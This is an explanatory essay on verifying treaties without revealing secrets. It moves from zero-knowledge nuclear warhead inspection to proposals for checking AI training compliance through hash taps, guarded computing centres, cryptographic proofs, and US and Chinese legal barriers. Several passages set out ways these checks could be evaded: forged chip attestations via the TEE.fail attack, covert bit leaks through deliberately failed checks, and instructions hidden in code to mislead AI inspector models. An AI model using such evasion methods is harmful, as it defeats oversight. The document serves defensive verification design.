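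Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, so the British could not let their Norwegian partners learn anything about a warhead's design. In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. The teams tracked the mock warhead through dismantling using seals, cameras and a simple information barrier they had developed together.

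Joint development helped with both checks, because each side knew what every part was for and could look for anything that did not belong. Simple electronics also helped, because they left fewer places to hide a change. But the inspectors still could not rule out that the host had altered a device while holding it. They also could not prove that the object they were following had been a real warhead at the start, because an unbroken chain of seals shows only that the object was not swapped along the way.

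*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the general weakness of information barriers. Because the secret exists as data inside the machine, the host has to worry about electronic snooping and the inspecting party about electronic tampering. No one had found it easy to build a barrier that both sides could trust.

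### Checking a warhead without measuring it

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the secret data. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one person can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Glaser and colleagues, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If they match, he can be fairly confident about the tenth pair, because a single bad pair would have had a 90 percent chance of being among the nine. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out what that number was.

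In a warhead inspection, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a row of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through where the object is thick or dense, so the pattern of counts would reveal the warhead's secret design. To prevent this, the host loads each detector before the inspection with enough counts to bring the total for a genuine warhead up to an agreed number.

The following figures are invented. With nothing in the way, each detector would record 1,200 counts.

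| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded in advance by the host | 500 | 800 |
| Added through a genuine warhead | 700 | 400 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Added through a fake with material missing near B | 700 | 550 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,200** | **1,350** |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, both totals are about 1,200, the same as an empty beam would have given, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35, its square root, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

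The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host could load detector A with exactly 500 counts every time, only the 700 neutrons from the warhead would vary, and an inspector who saw many totals could estimate that number from their spread. Philippe and colleagues avoid this by loading the detectors with neutrons too. The preload then varies in the same random way, and the spread of the totals is the same however the 1,200 is divided between preload and warhead.

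A dishonest host could still load detector B with 650 counts instead of 800, so that the fake also reached 1,200. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes behind which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead the inspector already trusts. If the host has prepared an honest set for the reference and a false set for a fake, the inspector will swap them half the time, and both totals will be wrong. According to slides by Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

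With more objects, the host's best strategy is to present one genuine reference and make all the others fakes with matching false preloads. If there are *n* objects in all, it gets away with this in one round with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and a 10 percent chance (β) that a wrong pairing passes by accident, a cheating host escapes detection 19 percent of the time. A second round reduces this to about 4 percent if the rounds are independent.

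#### What the experiments found

Glaser and colleagues first tested the idea in computer simulations, where it detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified weapon core and the replacement of plutonium with lead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reported that simulated inspections could detect diverted material with high reliability while revealing nothing. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* acknowledged that the inventors still had to demonstrate a practical physical system that ruled out snooping.

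Philippe and colleagues built a small version at Princeton. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Applying pressure reset the tubes. They needed no electronics while recording, so there was nothing in them to hack. The mock warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. Seven detectors stood behind it, each with a target count of about 1,200 bubbles.

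An object identical to the reference gave a flat result with no more scatter than chance would produce. The system easily detected three fakes: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect, because chance alone would produce a result that far from flat about 1.3 percent of the time. It would have passed under an agreement to reject only results with odds below 1 percent, so Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

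The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one beam energy and one viewing angle. It is good evidence that preloading works as the theory predicts, but weak evidence about how small a change the method could detect in a real warhead.

Other researchers have looked for a beam that identifies materials better. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposed using slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb at characteristic energies. In simulations, the method could compare a hollow sphere of bomb material with a template, while the physical set-up scrambled the data before any detector recorded it. The effect of small differences between genuine warheads had not yet been studied. In 2019 Ezra Engel and Areg Danagoulian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a similar method in the laboratory, using molybdenum and tungsten in place of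 uranium and plutonium.

#### Where the method could leak or fail

A team at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work for American nuclear weapons, reviewed the original proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues). The team liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could make other kinds of inspection more trustworthy too, but was less sure that the method would protect secrets outside a laboratory.

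The result is flat only if the test goes as planned. If the warhead sits slightly to one side of its expected position, its edges show up as too many counts in some detectors and too few in others. A smaller error might not show in one test but appear when the inspecting party adds up the results of many. If the beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show the host's preload, which is a complete negative of the secret image. The host would therefore risk revealing its design every time a genuine warhead failed the test.

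Keeping the preload secret also makes the equipment hard to authenticate. An inspector would want to see it reject a fake, but the result would reveal part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector learns whether any count is wrong but not where. They add that even the spread of the wrong counts might reveal something. Repeating the test to settle doubts would be slow, since a single measurement could take hours.

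The method needs a trusted reference because it shows only that objects are the same. If every container the host presents is empty, they will all match. Glaser and colleagues suggested taking the reference warhead from an active-duty missile chosen by the inspector, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The inspecting party would then have to keep that warhead under seal or in sight for as long as it wanted to compare others with it, so the host would have to let a rival's inspectors guard one of its nuclear weapons.

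## Can AI compliance be checked without showing inspectors the secrets?

Inspectors can use a neutron beam to compare two warheads without turning either design into data. AI secrets are already data, so checking them requires someone to run calculations on them and release almost nothing. The main proposals do this in layers. People first confirm what hardware is in the building and how it is connected, while taps and sensors take fingerprints of what the hardware does. A guarded computing centre then examines a small sample of the records behind those fingerprints. Each layer exposes more about the host, which would want to stop as soon as the question in the agreement was answered.

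### Counting chips at a separate site

Escorted visits reveal the least at a site that the host uses only for AI. The host could give the site its own fence, power supply and network connection, and move government tenants elsewhere before the first visit. An inspector who strayed from the agreed route would then see more AI chips rather than an intelligence agency's servers. This separation is cheap for a data centre that is still being designed, but expensive for one that already houses a mix of customers.

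Separation helps less when the secret work needs AI chips. Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may have to cover very sensitive uses of AI. If the host moves those uses to an exempt site, the inspecting party will want assurance that no forbidden training can happen there. Keeping the site small would help, because a run that needs 5 million chip-hours would take 500 chips about 14 months. An outsider could roughly check the site's size from its power lines. But the agreement would have to cover a larger military cluster, where inspectors would be close to the secrets that separation was meant to protect.

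Inspectors at a declared site could start from a list of its equipment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adapts the inventories of nuclear material that states give the International Atomic Energy Agency. A data centre would confidentially declare its chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea as having low feasibility at present because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Inspectors checking a limit on training would need only part of this information, because the chips and the links between them largely determine how big a training run the site can support. Spare cooling equipment mostly shows how far the host could expand.

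Inspectors would also trace the cables, because a tap misses anything that travels on an undeclared cable. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, so visits could begin before the other layers exist. The visits probably wouldn't stay brief, because *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. It suggests sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals and send the inspecting party only an alarm, and possibly guards from varied backgrounds. A resident team would learn the site's routines far better than occasional visitors could, so the host would give up some physical security to protect its weights and code.

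### Taps that send only fingerprints

A file's fingerprint is called a hash. A public calculation turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to an unknown file. Cryptographers call giving inspectors the hash a commitment, because the host can't then substitute a different file without being caught.

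Cankaya and colleagues would put taps where data enters and leaves the data centre. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. The tap's outgoing signal passes through a splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, that gives the host an identical copy. The host has its own record of the traffic, so it can recompute every hash and would notice any extra data.

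A rigged tap might still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the forum draft has the host's equipment convert the light into an electrical signal and back, then send it on at times the tap can't control. Another splitter sends the inspecting party's device a copy of what the host forwarded, so the host can't alter the hashes unnoticed. Each side has to trust its own processors and the glass parts, which contain no electronics and which both sides can examine.

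Checking every message from every tap protects the host better than dismantling a random sample of taps, which would probably miss one altered device among thousands. The host should still scan the taps and take some apart, because a hidden radio would bypass the splitter. It should also cap how much data each tap may send.

Even perfect taps would reveal a little. The number of hashes shows how busy the data centre is. Any labels the host chooses to add would reveal more, such as whether a group of hashes covers an answer to a user or a file download. Hashes could also help a rival confirm what it has stolen. If the inspecting party has a stolen file that might be the host's newest model, and the host has committed to that file, the inspecting party can hash its own copy and see whether the hashes match. The host can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the file before hashing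 it.

Taps at the edge of a data centre can't detect a forbidden training run inside, though they can make it hard to get the results out. Detecting the run would require taps on the much faster links between chips. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether splitters work at those speeds. Cankaya and colleagues have designed their device but not yet built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

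#### Restricting the hardware instead of reading the records

Checking a ban on large training runs at a site might require no records. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, relies on a difference between training and inference. Small groups of chips can answer users separately, but chips training a leading model have to keep combining their results. A host that can show its chips work in separate compartments can therefore rule out such training without revealing what any of them computed. The very slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips would enforce the same separation physically.

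*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained version of a model would disappear before the host could finish copying it elsewhere. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that get around such restrictions, unless AI greatly sped up their research. But the forum draft estimates that a verified wipe of all the working memory in a group of servers would take tens of minutes, so wipes every few minutes would have to be much faster or cover less. These restrictions also can't show that a permitted training run stayed within its limits.

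### A computing centre guarded by both sides

In a mutually verified data centre, machines examine the records of a permitted run. The inspecting party fears that the host will rig these machines to approve everything, and the host fears that they will copy its model. Under nested guarding, the inspecting party guards the machines in an inner room to prevent tampering. The host guards the outer room, searches everyone who leaves, and controls the exits and every cable to the outside, so the machines can read its weights but have no way to send them out.

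Anything that has held the model's weights must stay inside the facility or be destroyed, so the inspecting party has to rely on its guards and on examining identical spares.

The forum draft would put the centre inside the host's facility, so that sensitive data never left the site, even encrypted. A single shared centre would leave fewer places to guard, but the host would have to send its secrets there. The draft also calls for at least three separate computers: one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. A result could leave only if all three agreed. This makes the result much harder to rig, but it puts the host's model on three sets of machines.

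Modern AI chips are too complicated for either side to vet completely. The draft proposes putting a simple, carefully checked computer in charge of them. It gives the AI chips the inputs but not the answer the host claimed. A rigged chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the answer it would need to match.

#### Checking one training run

Suppose a host says it trained a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, in 100,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The host divides the run into 1,000 segments of 100 steps. At the end of each segment, it saves the weights (about 810 gigabytes) and sends the inspecting party hashes of the weights, data and code, but keeps the originals.

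Once it has the hashes, the inspecting party picks 50 segments at random. It waits until then because a host that knew the choice earlier could keep honest records for those 50 alone. For each chosen segment, the host sends the starting weights, data, code and settings into the centre. A trusted machine checks them against the hashes and repeats the 100 steps. If the resulting weights match the next hash, the segment passes.

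If 100 of the 1,000 segments were false, the inspectors would have a more than 99 percent chance of picking at least one. If only ten were false, their chance would be about 40 percent. The two sides would therefore have to decide whether a host could do anything dangerous with one percent of the run's computing.

Repeating 50 segments takes 5 percent as much computing as the original run. If 16,000 chips did the training in 60 days, a centre with 1,000 similar chips would need 48 days to check it. Repeating single steps would be far quicker, but the host would have to save the weights after every step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this would fill 81 terabytes every 100 steps. Over the whole run, the total would be 81,000 terabytes.

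A match shows that the training steps are real, but not that the declared chips carried them out. A host could submit records from an earlier run while its chips did something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore compare the records with hashes that taps collected from the traffic between servers during the run.

Honest hosts could also fail the check, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. These differences can build up over many steps. The host therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions and how it divided the work, and use settings that make the results exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that such settings slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. Existing settings cut the speed of some chip-to-chip traffic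 by 64 to 89 percent when the work is divided in a way that many large runs use, and the researchers propose new software to avoid this.

#### Where the secrets are exposed

| Stage | Where the weights and code are | What the inspecting party learns |
|---|---|---|
| The host commits to its records | On the host's own machines | The hashes, and when each one arrived |
| The host submits the chosen segments | On a guarded link into the centre | Roughly how much data the host sent, if it can watch the link |
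| The centre repeats the training | Readable in the machines' memory | How long the check took |
| The result leaves | In the centre until someone wipes or destroys the storage | Pass or fail |

The danger is greatest while the centre repeats the training. Every segment it checks begins with a complete copy of the model at that point, so checking 5 percent of a run could expose far more than 5 percent of the secrets. A copy from late in training would be almost as valuable as the finished model, and the code that arrives with it contains the host's methods. Random sampling therefore reduces the computing needed but does little to limit what a security failure would expose.

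A rigged machine could also send a message by deliberately failing an honest segment. The forum draft counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes agreeing on how many to tolerate before investigating. But if the centre reports 50 results separately, a single fault can leak between five and six bits, because which segment fails also carries information. Reporting one result for the whole batch would reduce this to one bit.

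Even a small leak may be too much for some secrets. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, shows that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm. Two parties that have planned together can use a tiny channel to send the fact that matters most, such as whether a military project has succeeded.

### Sealed chips and their suppliers

Confidential computing, a mode that some chips offer, could do the same check with less guarding. The chip keeps data encrypted in memory and signs a report identifying the program it is running, so both sides could confirm that they had approved that program. Chips with this mode are already on sale, and it usually slows AI work only slightly.

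Checking AI compliance without showing inspectors the secrets depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret from anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected between a processor and its memory, they extracted signing keys from the sealed modes of Intel and AMD processors. They could then fake evidence that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its own sealed mode. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop physical attacks like this.

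Rivals inspecting each other would have that kind of access. A host that kept the machines could forge a report that they were running only approved code. In a mutually verified data centre, the inspecting party's guards would be close enough to attempt a similar attack on the weights. Sealed chips can't replace guards, but they are still worth using inside a guarded room because a thief would have to defeat both.

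Each side would also have to trust the chips' manufacturers, who could tamper with the silicon in ways that are hard to find even with an electron microscope. The forum draft recommends giving up on AI chips that both rivals could trust.

Others would attach a separate secure processor to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially made verification chips to take six to ten years, but that includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. The software is unfinished too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that it would take about four person-years just to build a tool that translates an AI chip's programs into a form the secure processor can check. It leaves open how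 hard it would be to disguise some non-compliant work as compliant.

### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof might allow the host to keep the weights on its own machines. The host runs an agreed calculation on them and produces a proof that the stated result is correct. Inspectors can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far more computation than the original calculation.

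| What the host proves | Parameters in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 81 million | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| One pass through the model | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | 13 billion | 13 minutes on one A100, an older AI chip |
| One step of light fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 4 minutes on an A100 |

These computing demands are easier to meet if the inspecting party checks only a sample. According to the forum draft, an audit needs hundreds to thousands of checks to be statistically useful. A thousand of the 13-minute proofs would take one A100 about nine days. The draft says proving time has grown roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger might take ten times as long per proof. Memory could be a bigger obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured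 several proof systems and found that they run out of memory before the speed of moving data limits them.

Methods that need less computation can give up some of the secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a randomly chosen path through the model for checking. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes, roughly half of which is weights. If the paths never overlapped, several thousand checks could reveal all of a 7-billion-parameter model. The method might suit a company auditing a model that anyone can download, but not a state protecting its best model.

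#### From single answers to whole training runs

A large training run is much harder to prove than a single answer. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of that computation by proving only randomly chosen steps. The host would repeat a chosen step on its own chips and give the intermediate numbers to a proof program. The program would confirm that the numbers matched the hashes from the original run, then check a random sample of the arithmetic.

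They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. The comparison with 500,000 is not quite fair, because their percentage leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. Their performance targets are also untested, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models rely on these techniques, so the method developed in those 36 months would cover only part of current training.

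*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a prototype from October, certifies the outcome of training instead of proving each step. Its overhead does not grow with the length of the run, and it handled models about a hundred times larger than those in the earlier training systems it was compared with. But because it doesn't prove each step, it can't show how much computing the run used, and a limit on training size depends on that figure.

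#### What a proof still reveals

Most existing systems hide the weights but make the model's architecture public, including the number of layers and how they connect. A developer may regard the architecture as one of its best algorithmic secrets. The forum draft cites a method that hides the architecture of image-recognition models and reveals only their approximate scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to do the same for language models by keeping the description of the training step private.

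Other clues come from how the host uses the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving answers from commercial AI services, lists what its proofs would leave visible: the amount of text in each request, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, response times, upper limits on size, outages, and when the developer updates the model. Customers can already see some of this. An inspecting party that collected all this information from every data centre could learn when the host releases new models and how reliable its service is.

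*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind cryptographic audits of models. One obvious risk for an agreement is that the host gives a valid proof that a harmless model is safe, then runs a different one. The inspecting party would still need taps or inspectors to check that the chips are running the model covered by the proof.

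### Could these methods work within a few years?

Harack and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, found plausible ways round every obstacle they identified, and propose combining several independent checks so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. They warn that a determined state could get round today's chip features, and the same warning applies to taps and sensors. Both groups are optimistic that engineers could build the necessary tools, but not that those tools are ready to install.

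By late 2026 researchers had built many of the parts needed for such checks. Prototypes could produce proofs for single answers and fine-tuning steps. The forum draft describes a program that exactly reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model, and a network switch that a team at Rice University reprogrammed to remove hidden messages from traffic. Amodo Design had begun experiments with wiping memory. In an April article for Lawfare, Harack cited a demonstration by the software group OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argued that all sides can inspect a checking program but not a human inspector's mind. The participants in that demonstration wanted it to succeed, whereas a rival would try to break it.

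No one has shown a complete system working between rivals. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and the forum draft still doesn't settle how to install the centre's machines or power them securely. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of the draft, objected that secret data centres would defeat the system. The author agreed and treated such centres as outside the design's scope.

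#### Many small answers

Repeated questions can extract a secret even if each answer is only yes or no. Suppose a rival knows that a training run used between 0 and 1,000 units of computing. It asks whether the run used more than 500, then, if the answer is yes, whether it used more than 750, and so on. Ten answers narrow the figure to about one unit. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance and allowing the question only once per run. That would be harder under a flexible system like the one in the forum draft, which lets the inspecting party re-examine old records with new software.

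The minimal-disclosure study that Daley cites measured leakage in six narrow tasks. It is useful evidence that designers can measure leakage rather than rely on promises, but much weaker evidence of how much an inspecting party could learn by asking questions for years and comparing the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and stolen documents. Daley notes that no safeguard inside the system can limit what intelligence services work out from other sources.

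### Rules that need a judge

A computer can compare a training run with a numerical limit, but how it should decide whether code counts as research into a forbidden method is much less clear. Some restrictions on research would need an expert to read the code and make a judgement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions and includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

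Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no general method can keep such checks zero-knowledge. In one example, a company wants to prove that a secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. If the company reports the result itself, it could invent one. If the customer orders the test, it has to submit the molecule and so learns the secret. An inspecting party that wants an expert's opinion on secret code has the same problem. Zero-knowledge methods may still be possible for particular checks.

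Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem. If the expert digitally signs each judgement, the host can prove to the inspecting party that it has a genuine, favourable judgement about the code it committed to, without showing them the code. But one person, the expert, still has to read the code and could remember it, and both sides have to trust the expert to judge honestly and keep quiet.

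A computing centre could let an AI model inspect its private files, then wipe the model's memory. The forum draft mentions Agentic Witnessing, a system in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Another team built an AI inspector that uses readings such as power and temperature to tell training from inference. AI inspectors would be much faster than people, but a host could mislead them by hiding instructions in its code.

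The host would want to examine the AI judge before letting it read anything secret. But with a full copy, the host could privately test thousands of disguises until one fooled the judge. The two sides could approve several judges and choose one at random after the host had committed to its code. The host would then need a disguise that worked on all of them, which would be harder to find unless the judges shared a weakness.

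## What would the United States and China each have to accept?

The United States and China could accept identical visits, sensors and data requests and still take very different risks, because they have different things to hide. Each would also have to change or waive some of its laws and let in people or equipment that its security services distrust.

### Who would lose more from a leak?

American developers have more to lose from stolen weights, because many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The best released American models are only slightly ahead of the best Chinese ones. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Stanford University figures that put the top American model 39 points above the top Chinese one in a ranking based on users' votes, which means it would win about 55 percent of direct comparisons. But such rankings leave out the stronger models that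 developers have not released.

A Chinese company that publishes its model weights can still lose as much as an American one if inspectors learn how it trained them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified and China had about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. If a Chinese developer found a training method that doubled what each chip could do, the American advantage would fall to 2.5 to one, then return to five to one if the method leaked. If an American developer found the method instead, the advantage would rise to ten to one, and a leak would bring it back to five to one. Either leak would change the balance by a factor of two.

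China has more to hide about its chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An inspector who recorded serial numbers could help American investigators find the middlemen. China might lose a source of chips for years, which could hurt it more than losing any one model. The United States would also have a legitimate reason to ask for the serial numbers, because comparing them with manufacturers' records is one of the best ways to find undeclared chips. A neutral office could make the comparison and report only how many chips were missing. The United States could also promise not to prosecute anyone based on an inspection, but China might doubt a promise that the next Congress could withdraw.

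Both countries would worry about military secrets, and public evidence doesn't show which has more at stake. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so inspectors at a commercial American developer could come close to military work. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology.

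Even the number of visits is hard to set fairly. Suppose an agreement covers 100 American sites and 40 Chinese ones. If each side may visit 20 sites a year, American inspectors can see half of the Chinese sites, but Chinese inspectors can see only a fifth of the American ones. Visiting every site once a year would make coverage equal, but Chinese inspectors would then make 100 visits a year and American inspectors only 40. The United States would probably prefer the first rule and China the second.

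The leading country may also gain less from monitoring. Daley expects an agreement on mutual warning to appeal to both sides only if neither thinks a lead would last. If a large enough lead could bring lasting dominance, the country ahead would have little reason to give the warning that the country behind would welcome. The weaker side may also refuse. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China could make the same argument about computing power.

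### What American law would have to allow

An American company could break export law by showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector, even if nothing leaves the building. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Letting someone look at equipment or talking with them counts as a release if it reveals controlled technology.

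An inspector who only counted closed servers would probably see no export-controlled technology, but one who was told how a chip works or shown source code might. Whether the rules applied would depend on the item, because they exclude published information, and the AI chip controls introduced in 2022 initially excluded deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States). A company's lawyers would want a clear exemption before they let anyone in. One precedent is an exception that lets exporters send equipment and software to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspections without a separate licence. Washington could fairly easily extend that exception to an AI inspectorate, but an exemption for Chinese government officials would be much harder to defend in Congress.

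Companies would also want to know who pays if a secret leaks. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and the government must pay for property it takes. When Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into US law in 1998, it let companies sue the US government for harm international inspectors caused, and made it policy to recover the money from the foreigners responsible. The Senate also insisted that chemical samples collected in the United States must not leave the country for analysis.

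An AI agreement could copy both protections, but compensation would work badly for a leaked idea. A developer would have to put a price on its method and show that a rival had learned it from an inspector, rather than from a former employee or the rival's own research. A court might decide the claim years after the secret had lost its value, and money would not restore the United States' lead.

American officials and companies have said enough about Chinese spying to make any such exemption controversial. In 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case on China roughly every 12 hours. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, according to Huxiu. A year earlier, Anthropic had stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. It argued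 that Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services.

Critics most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. An American host would therefore assume that even an independent-minded Chinese engineer might have no lawful way to refuse a request for information after a visit.

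These statements are good evidence of what American companies would object to, but weaker evidence of how much they have lost. The FBI's figure is a count of investigations, which may find nothing, and AI developers gain commercially from restrictions on their Chinese competitors. CSET notes that Chinese intelligence services have a documented history of collecting foreign technology, but warns that an excessive response could weaken the industry it is meant to protect.

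### What Chinese law would have to allow

China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets as well as other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests" that someone steals, buys or unlawfully provides for a foreign organisation. The law doesn't list what qualifies, but an inventory of AI chips, a floor plan or a record of breakdowns could. A Chinese technician who answered an inspector's question honestly might later face an investigation if officials decided that the answer had revealed protected information.

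Other Chinese laws leave room for inspections. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lets Chinese organisations provide secrets to foreigners under separate state rules. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval, but it requires the authorities to handle their requests for data under China's treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. An AI agreement could use similar wording and list exactly what staff may show and tell inspectors.

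In the United States, Congress or a court could block an inspection that the president had approved. China's leaders could authorize one more easily, but Chinese officials could later decide that a permitted disclosure had been a crime. American negotiators would therefore want written protection for Chinese staff who cooperate, both out of fairness and because staff who fear prosecution might not answer accurately.

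Interviews would be especially difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. A government with that worry is unlikely to let American officials question the same people in Beijing.

China accepts foreign inspectors in other fields. It has received hundreds of OPCW inspections, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force. But it has tried to keep control over when inspections happen. In the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, China feared that other countries would use intelligence to demand unjustified inspections. It wanted a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 51-member council to approve each one,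 and the negotiators settled on 30 votes. The final text also says states must respect other states' sovereignty when they gather evidence. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

A similar vote on AI inspections would protect China from repeated American demands, but a country with enough supporters could also block a justified inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. They argue that states rarely demand inspections of a country with a great-power protector. China and the United States are both great powers, and each would be reluctant to accept automatic inspections of its facilities that it could not vote to block.

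### Location tracking or a back door?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. In its notice, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and back doors" (漏洞后门) and submit evidence. The regulator referred to American legislators who wanted exported chips to report their location, and to unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

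Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. On 1 August a commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how China could trust the company and called for convincing proof. Four days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building back doors into chips would help hackers and hostile states.

The regulator's notice contained no evidence of a back door in the H20. The summons also suited China's industrial policy, because Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the chip, and Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. But China had reasons to be suspicious. NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked described agents intercepting American network equipment bound for foreign customers and adding surveillance devices. Other leaked documents showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, China's leading maker of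 network equipment and AI chips. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

Researchers have proposed chips that prove their location as one tool for checking an AI agreement. American officials would see this as a way to find undeclared chips, but Chinese officials would see the feature that the regulator had complained about. A sealed chip that signs reports on its own work has a similar problem, because an American company controls the design that makes the signature believable. If China accepted such reports about its own data centres, it would be relying on a supplier from the country inspecting it.

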